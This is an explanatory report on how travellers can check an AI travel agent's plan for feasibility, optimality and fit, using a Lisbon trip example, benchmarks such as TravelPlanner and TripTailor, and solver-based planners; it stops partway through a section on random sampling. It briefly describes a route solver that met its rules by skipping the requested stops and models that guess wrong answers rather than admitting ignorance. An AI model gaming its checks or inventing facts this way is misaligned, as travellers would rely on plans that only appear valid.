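# Trust in AI travel agents: how users can verify that an automated plan is feasible, optimal and fitted to their needs

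## What it means to check an automated travel plan

An AI travel agent is software that searches for flights, hotels and activities, chooses among them and sometimes books them. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. The agent returns a finished plan, whereas older travel websites list results and let the customer choose. The customer has to decide whether to accept the plan, and may never see the options it was drawn from.

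Suppose three adults want to fly from London to Lisbon for four nights and have £1,800 to spend between them. An agent proposes flights, a hotel and some sightseeing for £1,720. One of the three cannot walk more than 1 km at a stretch, and nobody told the agent. The travellers can easily see that the plan is £80 under budget, but they can't tell from that alone whether it is feasible, optimal or suited to their needs.

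### From a request to a booking

An agent gets from a request to a reservation in roughly five steps:

1. It turns the request into exact terms, such as dates, airports, the number of travellers and a spending limit.
2. It collects options, either through a data connection to the seats and rooms on sale or by operating a company's website in a browser.
3. It discards the options that break the terms and ranks the rest.
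4. It combines the best of them into an itinerary and presents this to the user.
5. Once the user approves, it sends the order and the payment to the seller, whose booking system confirms or refuses the reservation.

People rarely ask for a trip in terms exact enough to book. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, gives the example of a request to book a trip "within company policy", which doesn't specify whose policy applies or what it restricts. Somebody has to settle such questions before booking. If the agent does so without telling the traveller, the traveller may never learn that there was a choice.

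A test of Dots, an agent that OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) released in September 2026, shows this on a small scale. In *먼저 챙기는 AI 비서 '닷츠'*, the Korean reporter Seo (서, 2026) asked it to look into transport and lodging for a weekend in Gangneung. Dots looked up trains, searched accommodation sites and checked the distances from the station and to nearby sights. It then narrowed the list mainly to places reachable by bus from the station, sorted them by price and location, and found the booking page. The request had not mentioned buses, but Dots disclosed the criterion, so Seo could have objected to it. It was a sensible guess for someone arriving by train, but it would have needlessly removed good options for someone with a car.

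An itinerary on a screen is a proposal until the airline's system accepts the order, and the fare or the seat may disappear in the meantime. Mills quotes Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, an IT services company, as saying that AI can recommend but "the system of record has to commit". The system of record is the database that holds the authoritative version of a booking. Cognizant presented the interview series and sells services in this market, which is a reason to discount its forecasts, but this point describes how reservations already work.

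### What the products of late 2026 can do

Several consumer products could take on at least part of the Lisbon trip by December 2026. They differ in how far they go.

Meta's Muse goes furthest in acting for the user. *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as a personal agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Meta says it can book travel, fill in forms in its own browser and keep working after the user closes the app. According to Caribbean News Digital's *Meta lanza nuevo agente de IA con capacidades para hacer reserva*, Muse can search for and book flights through Duffel, which connects software to airlines' inventory, or it can use an airline's own website. The two routes may offer different flights or fares.

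Muse reached the UK on November 23, 2026. A day later, easyJet announced that UK customers could use it to search flights and packages, compare live prices and complete a booking after giving permission, as Airways Magazine's *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval* reports. The airline's October link with ChatGPT only lets customers search live options before continuing to easyJet's website.

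Dots has also spread quickly. On December 2, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced the release of Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, including in the UK. OpenAI lists travel arrangements among the tasks Dots can handle, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that it works on its own virtual computer in the cloud, starts with little access to anything else and asks for permission when a task requires more.

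In AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, users can compare live flight and hotel information and build an itinerary. Sood (2026) reports in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent* that it now also tracks fares in more than 180 countries and shows prices in points or miles. In the US, it can also book hotel rooms. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* that this service began with ten partners and that the hotel remains the merchant of record, the business that charges the customer and answers for the sale. Because the Lisbon travellers are booking from London, they would have to pay for their hotel elsewhere.

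United (2026) announced in November that it was restricting unauthorised third-party AI agents, both on its own platforms and through travel agencies and aggregators. The airline cited exposed account details, unintended purchases and the requirement that a human acknowledge at check-in that bags contain no banned substances. Mills reports that Andrew Jordan of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies, considers such limits temporary. He may be right, but Travelport has a commercial interest in the outcome. For now, the flights an agent can find depend partly on business arrangements that the traveller does not know about.

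Meta requires Muse to get the user's approval for every purchase, and Airways Magazine adds that each approval covers only what the user authorised. A separate program called Sentinel controls what Muse may do on the internet. It can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). These controls limit what Muse may do, but they don't check whether the hotel is any good. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones.

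A traveller can therefore approve the £1,720 plan in two seconds without checking it. How much an approval step helps depends on what the screen shows, and Airways Magazine found no description of easyJet's final approval screen in the airline's release or in Meta's guides.

### Three claims in one plan

An agent that proposes a trip is in effect making three claims about it, and each calls for different evidence.

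One claim is that the plan is feasible, meaning the travellers can carry it out as written, within the stated rules and the facts of the world. Testing this requires the plan and those facts. For Lisbon, the flights have to run on the chosen dates with three seats on sale at the quoted fare, and a single sold-out flight would make the plan infeasible. The hotel needs space for all four nights. The total must stay within £1,800, which is a hard constraint (a condition the plan has to meet).

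Another claim is that the plan is optimal, meaning that no available option scores better on a stated objective. To check this, travellers need the plan, the option set (all the flights, hotels or itineraries that the agent could have chosen) and an objective for ranking the options. A budget only rules out trips that cost too much and doesn't rank the rest. A price of £1,720 is within the £1,800 limit, but it would be optimal for price only if no other trip meeting the same terms cost less. If the three travellers cared most about a short journey, a different trip might be best. Without a stated objective, "the best trip" has no definite meaning and can't be tested.

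Optimality is also easier to disprove than to prove. One cheaper trip on the same terms is enough to disprove it, but proving it requires accounting for every alternative. An agent that cannot search one airline's fares may miss a better trip, even if it finds the best of those it searched.

The remaining claim is that the plan fits the travellers' actual needs, including those they did not state. The evidence for this comes from the travellers themselves, since no timetable or hotel listing shows that one of these three people cannot walk more than 1 km. An agent with a memory does somewhat better, and Meta says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, but in the Lisbon case nobody had mentioned the walking limit.

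The walking limit also shows that the same problem can fall under different claims, depending on what the travellers stated. Had they stated the limit, it would have been a hard constraint, and a plan with a 1.5 km walk would have been infeasible. Because they did not, the same plan may be feasible, and even the cheapest on offer, but it is still wrong for one of them.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

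People use the word "trust" for three different things. Confidence is how likely a user thinks it is that this particular plan is right. Trust is the user's general willingness to depend on the agent. Reliance is acting on the plan, whatever the user feels about it. One of the Lisbon travellers might have little trust in AI agents and only 60% confidence in this plan, but still rely on it fully by booking it because the fare expires at midnight.

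Call a plan right when the claims that matter to the travellers hold, and wrong when one of them fails. The user either accepts the plan or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan is right** | Justified reliance: a good trip goes ahead | Underreliance: the user gives up a good plan |
| **Plan is wrong** | Overreliance: the user books a faulty trip | Justified rejection: the user avoids the fault |

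Overreliance is accepting the agent's output when it is wrong. A user with calibrated trust trusts output that is right and distrusts output that is wrong, so their decisions fall mostly in the top-left and bottom-right cells.

Being able to check a plan is different from trusting it more. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans, of which 80 are right. A user who cannot tell the right plans from the wrong ones accepts 60, of which 48 are right and 12 are wrong. The company then adds an attractive map, and the user accepts 90 plans, of which 72 are right and 18 are wrong. The user now accepts 50% more plans, but one in five of them is still wrong, so the map has not improved the user's judgment. A feature that led the user to accept 76 right plans and 4 wrong ones would improve it.

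Overreliance does little harm while people are only browsing. Mills also quotes Jordan of Travelport on this, who said that people need much more trust once they commit their own money, and compared their hesitation to the public's slow acceptance of self-driving cars. This is an executive's impression, but it fits the table, because after payment the bottom-left cell means a bad trip instead of just a bad suggestion.

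### What a check may cost

Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person can tell whether a claim about the plan is true, and it varies between claims in the same plan. Adding up the Lisbon prices takes a minute and gives a definite answer, but confirming that no cheaper trip exists could take an evening and still leave doubt.

The cost matters because the traveller always has the alternative of planning the trip without an agent. Suppose that this would take *C* hours, that a check of the agent's plan takes *k* hours, and that the plan has a probability *p* of being wrong. Assume for simplicity that the check always gives the correct verdict, and that a traveller who finds a fault plans the trip from scratch. The expected time is then *k* + *pC*, and using the agent saves time only if

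*k* + *pC* < *C*, or equivalently *k* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

A travel agent that makes mistakes saves time only if checking its plan takes less time than planning the trip oneself, by a margin that grows with the agent's error rate. Suppose planning takes five hours and one plan in five is wrong. Replanning then adds an hour on average, so the check has to take less than four hours for the agent to save time. A one-hour check brings the expected total down to two hours. A traveller who checks by repeating the whole search spends six hours on average, one more than without the agent.

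The assumptions overstate how reliable checking is, because real checks miss faults. They also overstate the work of fixing a fault, because a traveller who finds a bad hotel can usually replace it and keep the flights instead of starting again. Reliability matters as much as speed, since approving a plan by reflex takes almost no time but catches almost no faults.

### How travellers check a plan today

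People who plan their own trips come to trust an itinerary as they build it. They research the places, read what earlier visitors wrote, and check the route on a map or timetable to see whether its parts connect. The research that produces the plan also serves as the check. *Travel Recommendations of Tomorrow*, a study of travellers who plan with generative AI, contrasts reading dozens of reviews and comparing websites with asking ChatGPT for a customised itinerary. It points out that people with an AI-made plan are dealing with content they did not retrieve themselves. Any research they do comes afterwards, as an additional task.

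The study began with interviews of 19 UK residents who were planning a leisure trip within three months. The participants liked answers that closely matched their needs, but three called the technology a "black box", a system whose inner workings the user cannot see. No participant was over 40, and all had used such tools or meant to, so the interviews are a poor guide to older or warier travellers. The study, which also included a US questionnaire, found overall that AI recommendations reduce the risk of information overload without necessarily making the decision easier. This may be because a short answer saves reading but leaves the traveller unsure whether to believe it.

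The familiar methods test feasibility and fit better than optimality. Researching a place tests whether it fits the user's needs, and its opening hours help show whether the plan is feasible. Cross-checking the route also tests feasibility. In the Lisbon case, it would also take only a few minutes to find any walk longer than 1 km this way, if someone thought to look. Neither method does much to test optimality, because both start from the places already in the plan and so would miss a better hotel that the agent passed over.

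## Checking that the trip can be carried out

Feasibility is the most mechanical of the three claims to check. It involves writing down the conditions the trip must meet, looking up the facts it depends on and adding up the times. It helps to work in that order, because a schedule that assumes the wrong opening hours is useless even if the times add up. A traveller can do this with a calendar and a few websites, and software can do much of it faster.

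### Turning the request into rules

"Four nights in Lisbon for three adults, £1,800 at most" states a few rules outright. Others go without saying, for instance that nobody can visit a museum before their plane has landed. A program cannot apply a rule that goes without saying, so someone has to spell it out. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them), includes these among its tests for travel plans:

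- The first activity must start at or after the time the first flight or train arrives.
- The last activity must end at or before the time the final flight or train departs.
- The accommodation must cover the whole stay with no gaps between bookings.
- On full days, travel within the city must take up no more than 35% of the activity time.

What a rule catches depends on its exact wording. On its own, the departure rule would accept a walking tour that ends at 17:55 before a flight at 18:00. VeriTrip's budget rule lets a plan go 10% over the limit, so a £1,980 trip would pass even though the Lisbon travellers have only £1,800. Such rules may be fine for comparing models, but a traveller would probably want two hours at the airport and no overspending.

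Few people will write such rules themselves. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes them for the user. A language model drafts a plan, and a rule translator, strictness sliders and a model checker help the user check it.

The rule translator works in four steps:

1. A language model picks out the constraints in the user's request and sorts them into categories, such as fixed times, the order of events and things that must not happen together.
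2. It rewrites each constraint as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold, what must eventually happen and what must hold until something else happens. "No sightseeing until the bags are at the hotel" is a rule of this kind.
3. It converts the formula into code that the model checker can read.
4. It translates the result back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can ask for another attempt at the rest. Only ticked rules count.

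The English version helps the user catch a misreading of the request. It helps less when the formula is weaker than the English, as in one of VeriPlan's own templates. The formula for a dinner party at 6 pm on Wednesday requires at most that the party happen at or after that time, so a plan that started it at 9 pm would pass. If the system treated a 13:30 museum ticket the same way, it would accept an arrival at 13:45.

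Once the rules are right, the user sets how strict each one is. A rule set to 100% is a hard constraint, so VeriPlan rejects any plan that breaks it. Below 100%, a plan that breaks the rule can still count as valid, but the system is supposed to notify the user. However, VeriPlan selects the rules to check at random, weighted by strictness, so a less strict rule is more likely to be skipped. A traveller who relaxed "hotel near the metro" to 50% might therefore get no warning about a hotel far from any station. It would be safer to check every rule each time and use the strictness setting only to determine what happens when a plan breaks one.

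A model checker is a program that tests whether rules hold in every state a system can reach. In VeriPlan, the states are the successive steps of the plan. The checker either confirms the plan or lists the rules the plan breaks, and the language model uses the list to try again, up to three attempts in total. After that, the user can change the rules or their strictness and start over.

Checking a plan with VeriPlan is more dependable than asking a language model whether its own plan is right, because the checker applies the same rules in the same way every time. But VeriPlan still uses language models to turn the request into rules, and to turn both the rules and the plan into code. If any of those translations is wrong, the checker tests the wrong rules or the wrong version of the plan, even if it works correctly.

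### What the VeriPlan study measured

Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people recruited through university mailing lists. None of the three planning tasks involved travel. In one, the user had to escort members of a quarrelling family to a therapy room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. The other two involved cooking several versions of each dish for a dinner party and fitting work, tennis lessons and childcare into a week. Each participant did two of the tasks and used four versions of the system on each: the full system, one without the sliders, one without the rule translator, and the language model alone.

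Participants then rated each version on seven-point scales. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction. Removing the translator lowered the same three ratings. Removing the sliders significantly lowered only the usefulness rating, and four participants said they were unsure what the percentages did. No version was significantly easier to use than the full system.

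All of these measure how good the plans seemed to the people using them. Lee and colleagues did not report how many faults the plans contained, how many the participants found, or how often someone accepted a plan that broke a rule. The ratings therefore cannot show whether VeriPlan caught more errors or only felt more rigorous. A message that a plan breaks no rules could raise people's opinion of it even if the rules were wrong.

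The participants' behavior is more informative than their scores. Without the rule translator, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they could not correct it. One said that checking every solution by hand would take longer than working out a plan alone. People can evidently notice a wrong rule when they see it, which is a good reason to show them the rules. The study does not show whether they would notice a missing rule.

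### Checking the facts

A plan can satisfy every rule and still fail because it contains false information. Travellers need to check that each place exists and that its opening hours and prices are correct for the planned date. They also need to check that flights and trains exist, when they run and what they cost on that date. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of research on language models and travel, describes one project that checks sequences of flights against a commercial flight-data service and uses a matching set of rules to correct the invalid ones.

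*TravelEval* (2026) is a benchmark with separate measures for invented attractions, visits outside opening hours, failed transport connections and wrong costs. Its definition of a cost error is worth borrowing:

cost deviation = sum of |stated cost − actual cost| for every item ÷ total actual cost

Suppose the £1,720 Lisbon plan lists the flights at £540 and the hotel at £860, but they actually cost £600 and £800. The two mistakes cancel out, so the total is right and the budget check passes, but the cost deviation is still £120 ÷ £1,720, or about 7%. The travellers would discover the problem only if they changed one of the two bookings, and by then they would be working from a wrong price.

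TravelEval's measure for opening hours is more lenient. It counts a visit as an error only if the whole visit falls within closed hours, so a two-hour visit that starts half an hour before closing time isn't counted.

Agents sometimes get facts wrong even after looking them up. Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, built a planner from several cooperating agents and tested it on a fixed travel database. At first, 17.5% of its plans named at least one thing that was not in the database. The agents had trouble keeping exact names and numbers straight over a long conversation. With a shared notebook that stored every search result, the system made fewer than half as many errors in flight numbers.

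#### How small error rates add up

Even a short trip to Lisbon can depend on 30 facts. The date, departure time, arrival time and fare of two flights make eight. The hotel's existence, location, price and availability add four, and the existence, opening time and price of six attractions add 18.

If each fact is 98% likely to be right and errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 30 are right is

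0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

If an agent gets one fact in 50 wrong, about 45% of its plans with 30 facts would contain at least one error. To get all 30 facts right in 90% of plans, it would need to be about 99.65% accurate on each fact.

Errors in real plans are often related. If an agent has the wrong date, for example, several fares and opening times may also be wrong. For the same accuracy per fact, this clustering usually leaves more plans free of errors, but the faulty plans contain more errors on average. If each of 30 facts has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is at least 40% and at most 98%. It is 40% if no two errors ever occur in the same plan, and 98% if the facts are always all right or all wrong together.

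Checking a few facts at random does not help much. If errors are independent, verifying ten of the 30 facts raises the chance of a fully correct plan from 55% to 67%, and reaching 90% takes 25 checks. Most errors are minor, such as a museum ticket that costs €2 more than stated, but a flight on the wrong day can spoil the whole trip. It therefore makes sense to start with the facts that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

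#### How often models guess

When a search returns nothing useful, a language model may fill the gap from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it failed to give the correct one.

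Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. Claude Fable 5.1, from the AI company Anthropic, answers the largest share of questions correctly, 68%, but it guesses far more often when it doesn't know the answer. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46, so it gets about 22% of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 69%, because it gives wrong answers to about 22 of every 32 questions it fails to answer correctly.

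The model gets only about 22% of all the questions wrong, not 69%. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, but not travel. The figures also describe what models recall, so an agent with live access to an airline's fares should do better. They are most relevant to details that an agent couldn't find, such as a small museum's winter opening hours. A wrong answer about such a detail may reduce the traveller's trust in the agent, but it can do more harm if nobody notices it.

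### Checking the timing

With the rules and facts in place, the timing is a matter of arithmetic. A traveller arrives somewhere, waits if it is closed, spends some time there and moves on:

next arrival = max(arrival, opening time) + visit + travel

A visit starts at max(arrival, opening time), the later of the two times, because a traveller who arrives early has to wait for the place to open.

Suppose the Lisbon travellers leave their hotel at 9:00 and take 25 minutes to reach a museum that opens at 10:00. They spend 90 minutes there, travel 40 minutes to lunch, eat for 60 minutes, and then travel 35 minutes to a palace, where they have tickets for 13:30.

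| Stop | Arrive | Start | Finish | Travel to next stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, opens 10:00 | 9:25 | 10:00 | 11:30 | 40 min |
| Lunch | 12:10 | 12:10 | 13:10 | 35 min |
| Palace, entry at 13:30 | 13:45 | too late | | |

They arrive at 13:45, so the plan fails by 15 minutes. The itinerary looks fine at a glance, and the 35-minute wait outside the museum makes the morning seem relaxed. Leaving the hotel earlier would not help, because the museum does not open until 10:00.

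The useful quantity here is slack, which is how late a stop can start without making a later one fail. To calculate it, work backwards from the fixed appointment:

latest start = latest start of the next stop − travel − visit

slack = latest start − planned start

To enter the palace at 13:30, the travellers must start lunch by 11:55 and leave by 12:55. They must therefore leave the museum by 11:15, having started their visit by 9:45. They can't start before 10:00, so the slack is −15 minutes. The schedule fails because no stop can have negative slack. Each visit must also end before the place closes, which the formula for arrivals does not test.

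Cutting lunch to 45 minutes makes the day feasible but leaves no slack, so a single late tram could make the travellers late for the palace. Cutting it to 30 minutes leaves 15 minutes of slack from the museum onwards. The journey to the museum has more slack because the plan already includes a 35-minute wait there, so the travellers could arrive up to 50 minutes late and still reach the palace on time. Slack therefore varies within a day, and a plan is most vulnerable to delays between the last wait and the next fixed appointment.

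### What TravelPlanner measures

Researchers have automated many of these checks to compare AI planners. The most widely used benchmark, *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States. An agent searches a fixed database of nearly four million entries, mostly flights, and produces an itinerary that a program then scores.

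The program applies two groups of rules. Eight "commonsense" rules cover what any traveller would expect, for instance that the plan includes somewhere to sleep, doesn't repeat a restaurant and names only places in the database. The second group, the hard constraints, comes from the user's request and covers the budget, room type, house rules, cuisine and means of transport.

Xie and colleagues calculate two pass rates for each group:

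micro pass rate = rules passed, over all plans ÷ rules that apply, over all plans

macro pass rate = plans that pass all their rules ÷ all plans

The micro and macro pass rates can differ widely. If ten plans have ten rules each and every plan breaks exactly one, the micro pass rate is 90% and the macro pass rate is zero. The final pass rate is stricter still, because it counts only plans that pass every rule in both groups. It is the most relevant figure for travellers, who need the whole trip to work.

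In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo achieved a final pass rate of 0.6% when it had to search for the information itself, and 4.4% when Xie and colleagues supplied it. With the information supplied, the model satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense rules, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all of them. Some errors were basic, such as using the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, or repeatedly searching with the wrong date. Human annotators had found a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes each on average.

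Some benchmarks are less strict. *Trip+* (2026) runs pass-or-fail checks on completeness, evidence and whether a traveller could execute the plan, then averages the results into one feasibility score. A plan that failed one of ten execution checks and passed everything else would score about 97%, even if that failure was a missed connection that left the traveller stranded.

### Later results and TripTailor

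TravelPlanner scores have since risen, by amounts that depend heavily on how the system is built. Ou and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed 7.5% of the time as a single agent. It passed 25% of the time with several agents, the shared notebook and a coordinating agent that could send another agent back to revise a hotel or flight.

Revision also helped in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), where refining the draft plans raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35% in one comparison and from 20% to 45% in another. All the final pass rates are multiples of five, which would fit a sample of only about 20 trips, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

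In the comparison that ended at 35%, refinement made more plans fully valid but lowered the share of commonsense rules that the plans satisfied from 89% to 81%. Ou and colleagues saw something similar when they added the coordinating agent. A system can break more rules overall and still produce more trips that people could take if the broken rules are concentrated in fewer plans, so an average score does not show how many plans are usable.

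*TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was designed as a more realistic test. The benchmark contains more than 500,000 real places in 40 Chinese cities and nearly 4,000 itineraries, most of which began as highly rated plans from online travel agencies. It defines "feasibility" narrowly, requiring only that every item match the database and that nothing essential be missing. Budgets, meal prices and the length of visits come under "rationality".

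By that definition, 96.6% of the plans from OpenAI's GPT-4o were feasible. Only 21.5% also passed the rationality checks. The model had all the necessary information in front of it, and these were its pass rates on individual checks:

| Check | GPT-4o plans that passed |
|---|---|
| Every item matches the database | 96.6% |
| Nothing essential is missing | 100% |
| Total within budget | 76.8% |
| Visits of a suitable length | 64.2% |
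| Meals within the price range | 44.0% |

A company could truthfully advertise the first two rows as "97% feasible" even though nearly a quarter of its plans went over budget, so users who see such a figure should ask which rules it includes. Shen and colleagues point out that some plans with a small overspend were still good plans. That is true when the budget is a preference, but the Lisbon travellers have no more than £1,800.

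Neither TravelPlanner nor TripTailor lists opening hours among its checks, though TripTailor's database records them. Neither set of checks would detect the late arrival at the palace.

### Pairing a language model with a solver

The largest gains have come from taking part of the planning away from the language model. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) have the model translate a request into code, which then goes to Z3, a constraint solver. This is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions all at once.

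For Lisbon, the unknowns would be the flights, the hotel and the activity in each time slot. The conditions would include a total price of no more than £1,800, a hotel with room on all four nights and no activity starting before the plane lands. The solver searches for a combination that meets every condition, so any plan it finds obeys the rules. If it can prove that no such combination exists, the agent can tell the travellers that their dates and budget conflict, whereas a language model might have invented a cheaper hotel. Hao and colleagues allowed up to 30 minutes for each search, so the solver may also run out of time before it finds a plan or proves there is none.

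Shen and colleagues report a 97% success rate for this system on TravelPlanner, while *TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2025) gives 93.3% in its comparison. The figures may refer to different versions or test sets, but both are far above what language models achieved alone.

TriFlow does not use a general-purpose solver. Fixed rules first build a skeleton of the trip, and a language model fills in the details. Once the plan satisfies a constraint, no later step may break it. A final stage checks for remaining violations and revises the plan in up to eight rounds. TriFlow produced valid plans for 164 (91.1%) of TravelPlanner's 180 validation tasks, compared with 168 for the solver, and took an average of 23 seconds per plan instead of 246. On the hardest requests, one plan in five failed. On TripTailor, its final pass rate was 97.7%.

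| System | Final pass rate on TravelPlanner |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching for itself (Xie and colleagues) | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, working alone (Ou and colleagues) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents with a notebook (Ou and colleagues) | 25% |
| Draft plans after refinement (*LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*) | 35% and 45% |
| Rules with a language model (Chen and colleagues) | 91.1% |
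| Language model with a solver (Hao and colleagues) | 93.3% |

The rows come from different samples of tasks, so small gaps between them mean little, but large ones are harder to dismiss. TriFlow used GPT-4o, and the same model reached only 6.25% in the multi-agent system that Ou and colleagues built. Most of that difference must come from how the systems enforce the rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these results don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 would fail if they worked alone.

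Designers can also limit how much the language model translates. The solver-based planner in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) uses a fixed set of conditions that programmers wrote in advance, and a single call to the language model fills in the dates, budget and other requirements. This leaves fewer places for a translation error, but a fixed set cannot represent every request. *CRAFT* (2026) objects that several such systems handle only the kinds of constraint their designers foresaw, even though the language model lets people phrase a request however they like. If a traveller asks for a hotel with step-free access and the program has no such condition, it may ignore that requirement. The traveller can notice the omission only by comparing the list of rules with the original request.

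### What a passed check leaves open

A plan that passes every check is feasible according to certain rules and certain data. It can still fail if the rules are wrong.

*LLMAP* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports a test of solver-based route planning in which the solver tended to send people straight from the start to the destination. It skipped the places they wanted to visit because a route with no stops can hardly break a rule about stops. When the researchers added a rule that rewarded completing the visits, the solver met that rule and the time limit but broke others about how the tasks depended on one another. Someone looking at the first route would have seen the problem immediately, but the check found no errors. A program also cannot test a need that nobody stated, such as one traveller's 1 km walking limit.

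Rules can also leave out part of the physical world. CRAFT points out that benchmarks like TravelPlanner look up the travel time between two places in a table, so a planner can get a perfect score without working out a route. The 40 minutes listed between the museum and lunch might be correct on average but too short on a Sunday, when buses are less frequent.

Data also go out of date at different rates. A museum rarely closes permanently between planning and departure, but its hours may change with the season, and a fare can change within minutes. TravelPlanner avoids this problem by using a frozen database with flights from 2022. That makes comparisons between systems fair, but a 93% pass rate on frozen data does not mean that 93% of plans could be booked on a live system. Prices and seats need another check immediately before payment, even if someone checked them the day before.

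A plan can be correct when the traveller books it and still fail on the day because of delays. The main protection is slack in the schedule. With the 30-minute lunch, the Lisbon travellers can lose 15 minutes after the museum opens and still get into the palace, but not if the tram is 20 minutes late. A better check would compare the slack with how late each journey usually runs. Some of the data for this already exist. TripTailor's database lists the average delay and punctuality of its flights, although its scoring rules do not use them.

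When a delay or cancellation breaks the plan, travellers need to check the repair too. The solver-based planner in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* looks for a new itinerary that satisfies the rules, without trying to keep it close to the old one. If the Lisbon hotel cancelled, a system like this could find another hotel and move the museum visit, the lunch and the palace. The new plan might be feasible, but the travellers would have to check most of their 30 facts again. If the system replaced only the hotel, they would only have to check the new hotel's four facts and the journeys that start or end there.

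## Checking whether a better trip was missed

A plan can pass every feasibility check and still be a poor choice. The travellers cannot tell from the itinerary alone whether the £1,720 Lisbon trip is optimal, because that depends on their objective and on trips they never saw. They can still rule out some bad choices and limit how much they might be missing.

### Ruling out dominated options

Suppose an agent finds five fares for the same route and day:

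| Fare | Price | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| A | £120 | 7 h |
| B | £150 | 4 h |
| C | £165 | 5 h |
| D | £210 | 2 h 45 min |
| E | £220 | 3 h 30 min |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B is £15 cheaper than C and an hour faster, so B dominates C. D also dominates E, because it is £10 cheaper and 45 minutes faster. A traveller who cares only about price and time has no reason to buy C or E, whatever weight they give each criterion. If an agent recommends C, the traveller can prove it wrong by pointing to B.

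Removing C and E leaves A, B and D, which form the trade-off frontier. The best choice among them depends on how the traveller weighs money against time. B costs £30 more than A and saves three hours, or £10 for each hour saved. D costs £60 more than B and saves an hour and a quarter, or £48 an hour. A is best for someone who values an hour at less than £10, B for someone who values it at between £10 and £48, and D for someone who values it at more than £48.

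Dominance depends on which criteria the comparison includes. If C's price includes a suitcase and B charges £30 for one, B no longer dominates C. The same is true if B involves a long walk between gates, which would matter to the Lisbon traveller who cannot walk more than 1 km.

Agents sometimes choose a worse option when an otherwise identical, better one is listed beside it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time. In some trials the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o chose a lower-rated listing in 71.7% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. When one listing was slightly cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Larger differences led to fewer mistakes, and newer models generally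 made fewer than older ones.

If the traveller gives no weights, the model's own preferences decide among the options on the frontier. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels, using 179 real properties in New York. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose rooms averaging $393. For one more point on a ten-point review score, GPT-5.4 would pay an estimated $107 more a night, its Mini version $222 and the still smaller Nano $500. A company that switched to a smaller model to save money could therefore send its customers to more expensive hotels. No single choice is a mistake, because nobody had told the model what a review point was worth.

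### A lower bound on the price

A lower bound is a figure that no valid trip can go below. One way to find it is to ignore whether the parts of a trip fit together and add up the cheapest acceptable version of each. Suppose the cheapest flights for the three Lisbon travellers cost £560, the cheapest suitable hotel £760 and the sightseeing they want £280. Every valid trip needs all three, so none can cost less than £1,600. It follows that

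possible saving ≤ price of the plan − lower bound = £1,720 − £1,600 = £120.

A £1,600 trip may not exist, since the cheapest flight might land after the cheapest hotel stops checking people in. The calculation shows only that the travellers are overpaying by at most £120. It also takes less work than comparing whole trips, because 40 pairs of flights and 60 hotels make 2,400 combinations but have only 100 prices to look up.

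The bound can be wrong if it leaves out a lower price. If an airline that bars AI agents sells the same flights for £480, the true bound is £1,520 and the possible saving is £200. A package that discounts the flights and hotel together could also cost less than the cheapest flights and hotel booked separately. A bound can also be correct but too low to be useful. If the cheapest hotel is a hostel that the travellers would never book but forgot to exclude, the bound might be £1,100, which leaves a gap of £620.

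### A random sample

Travellers can also draw some options at random and see whether any of them beats the plan. If a share *q* of all valid options is better than the plan, the chance that *n* random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

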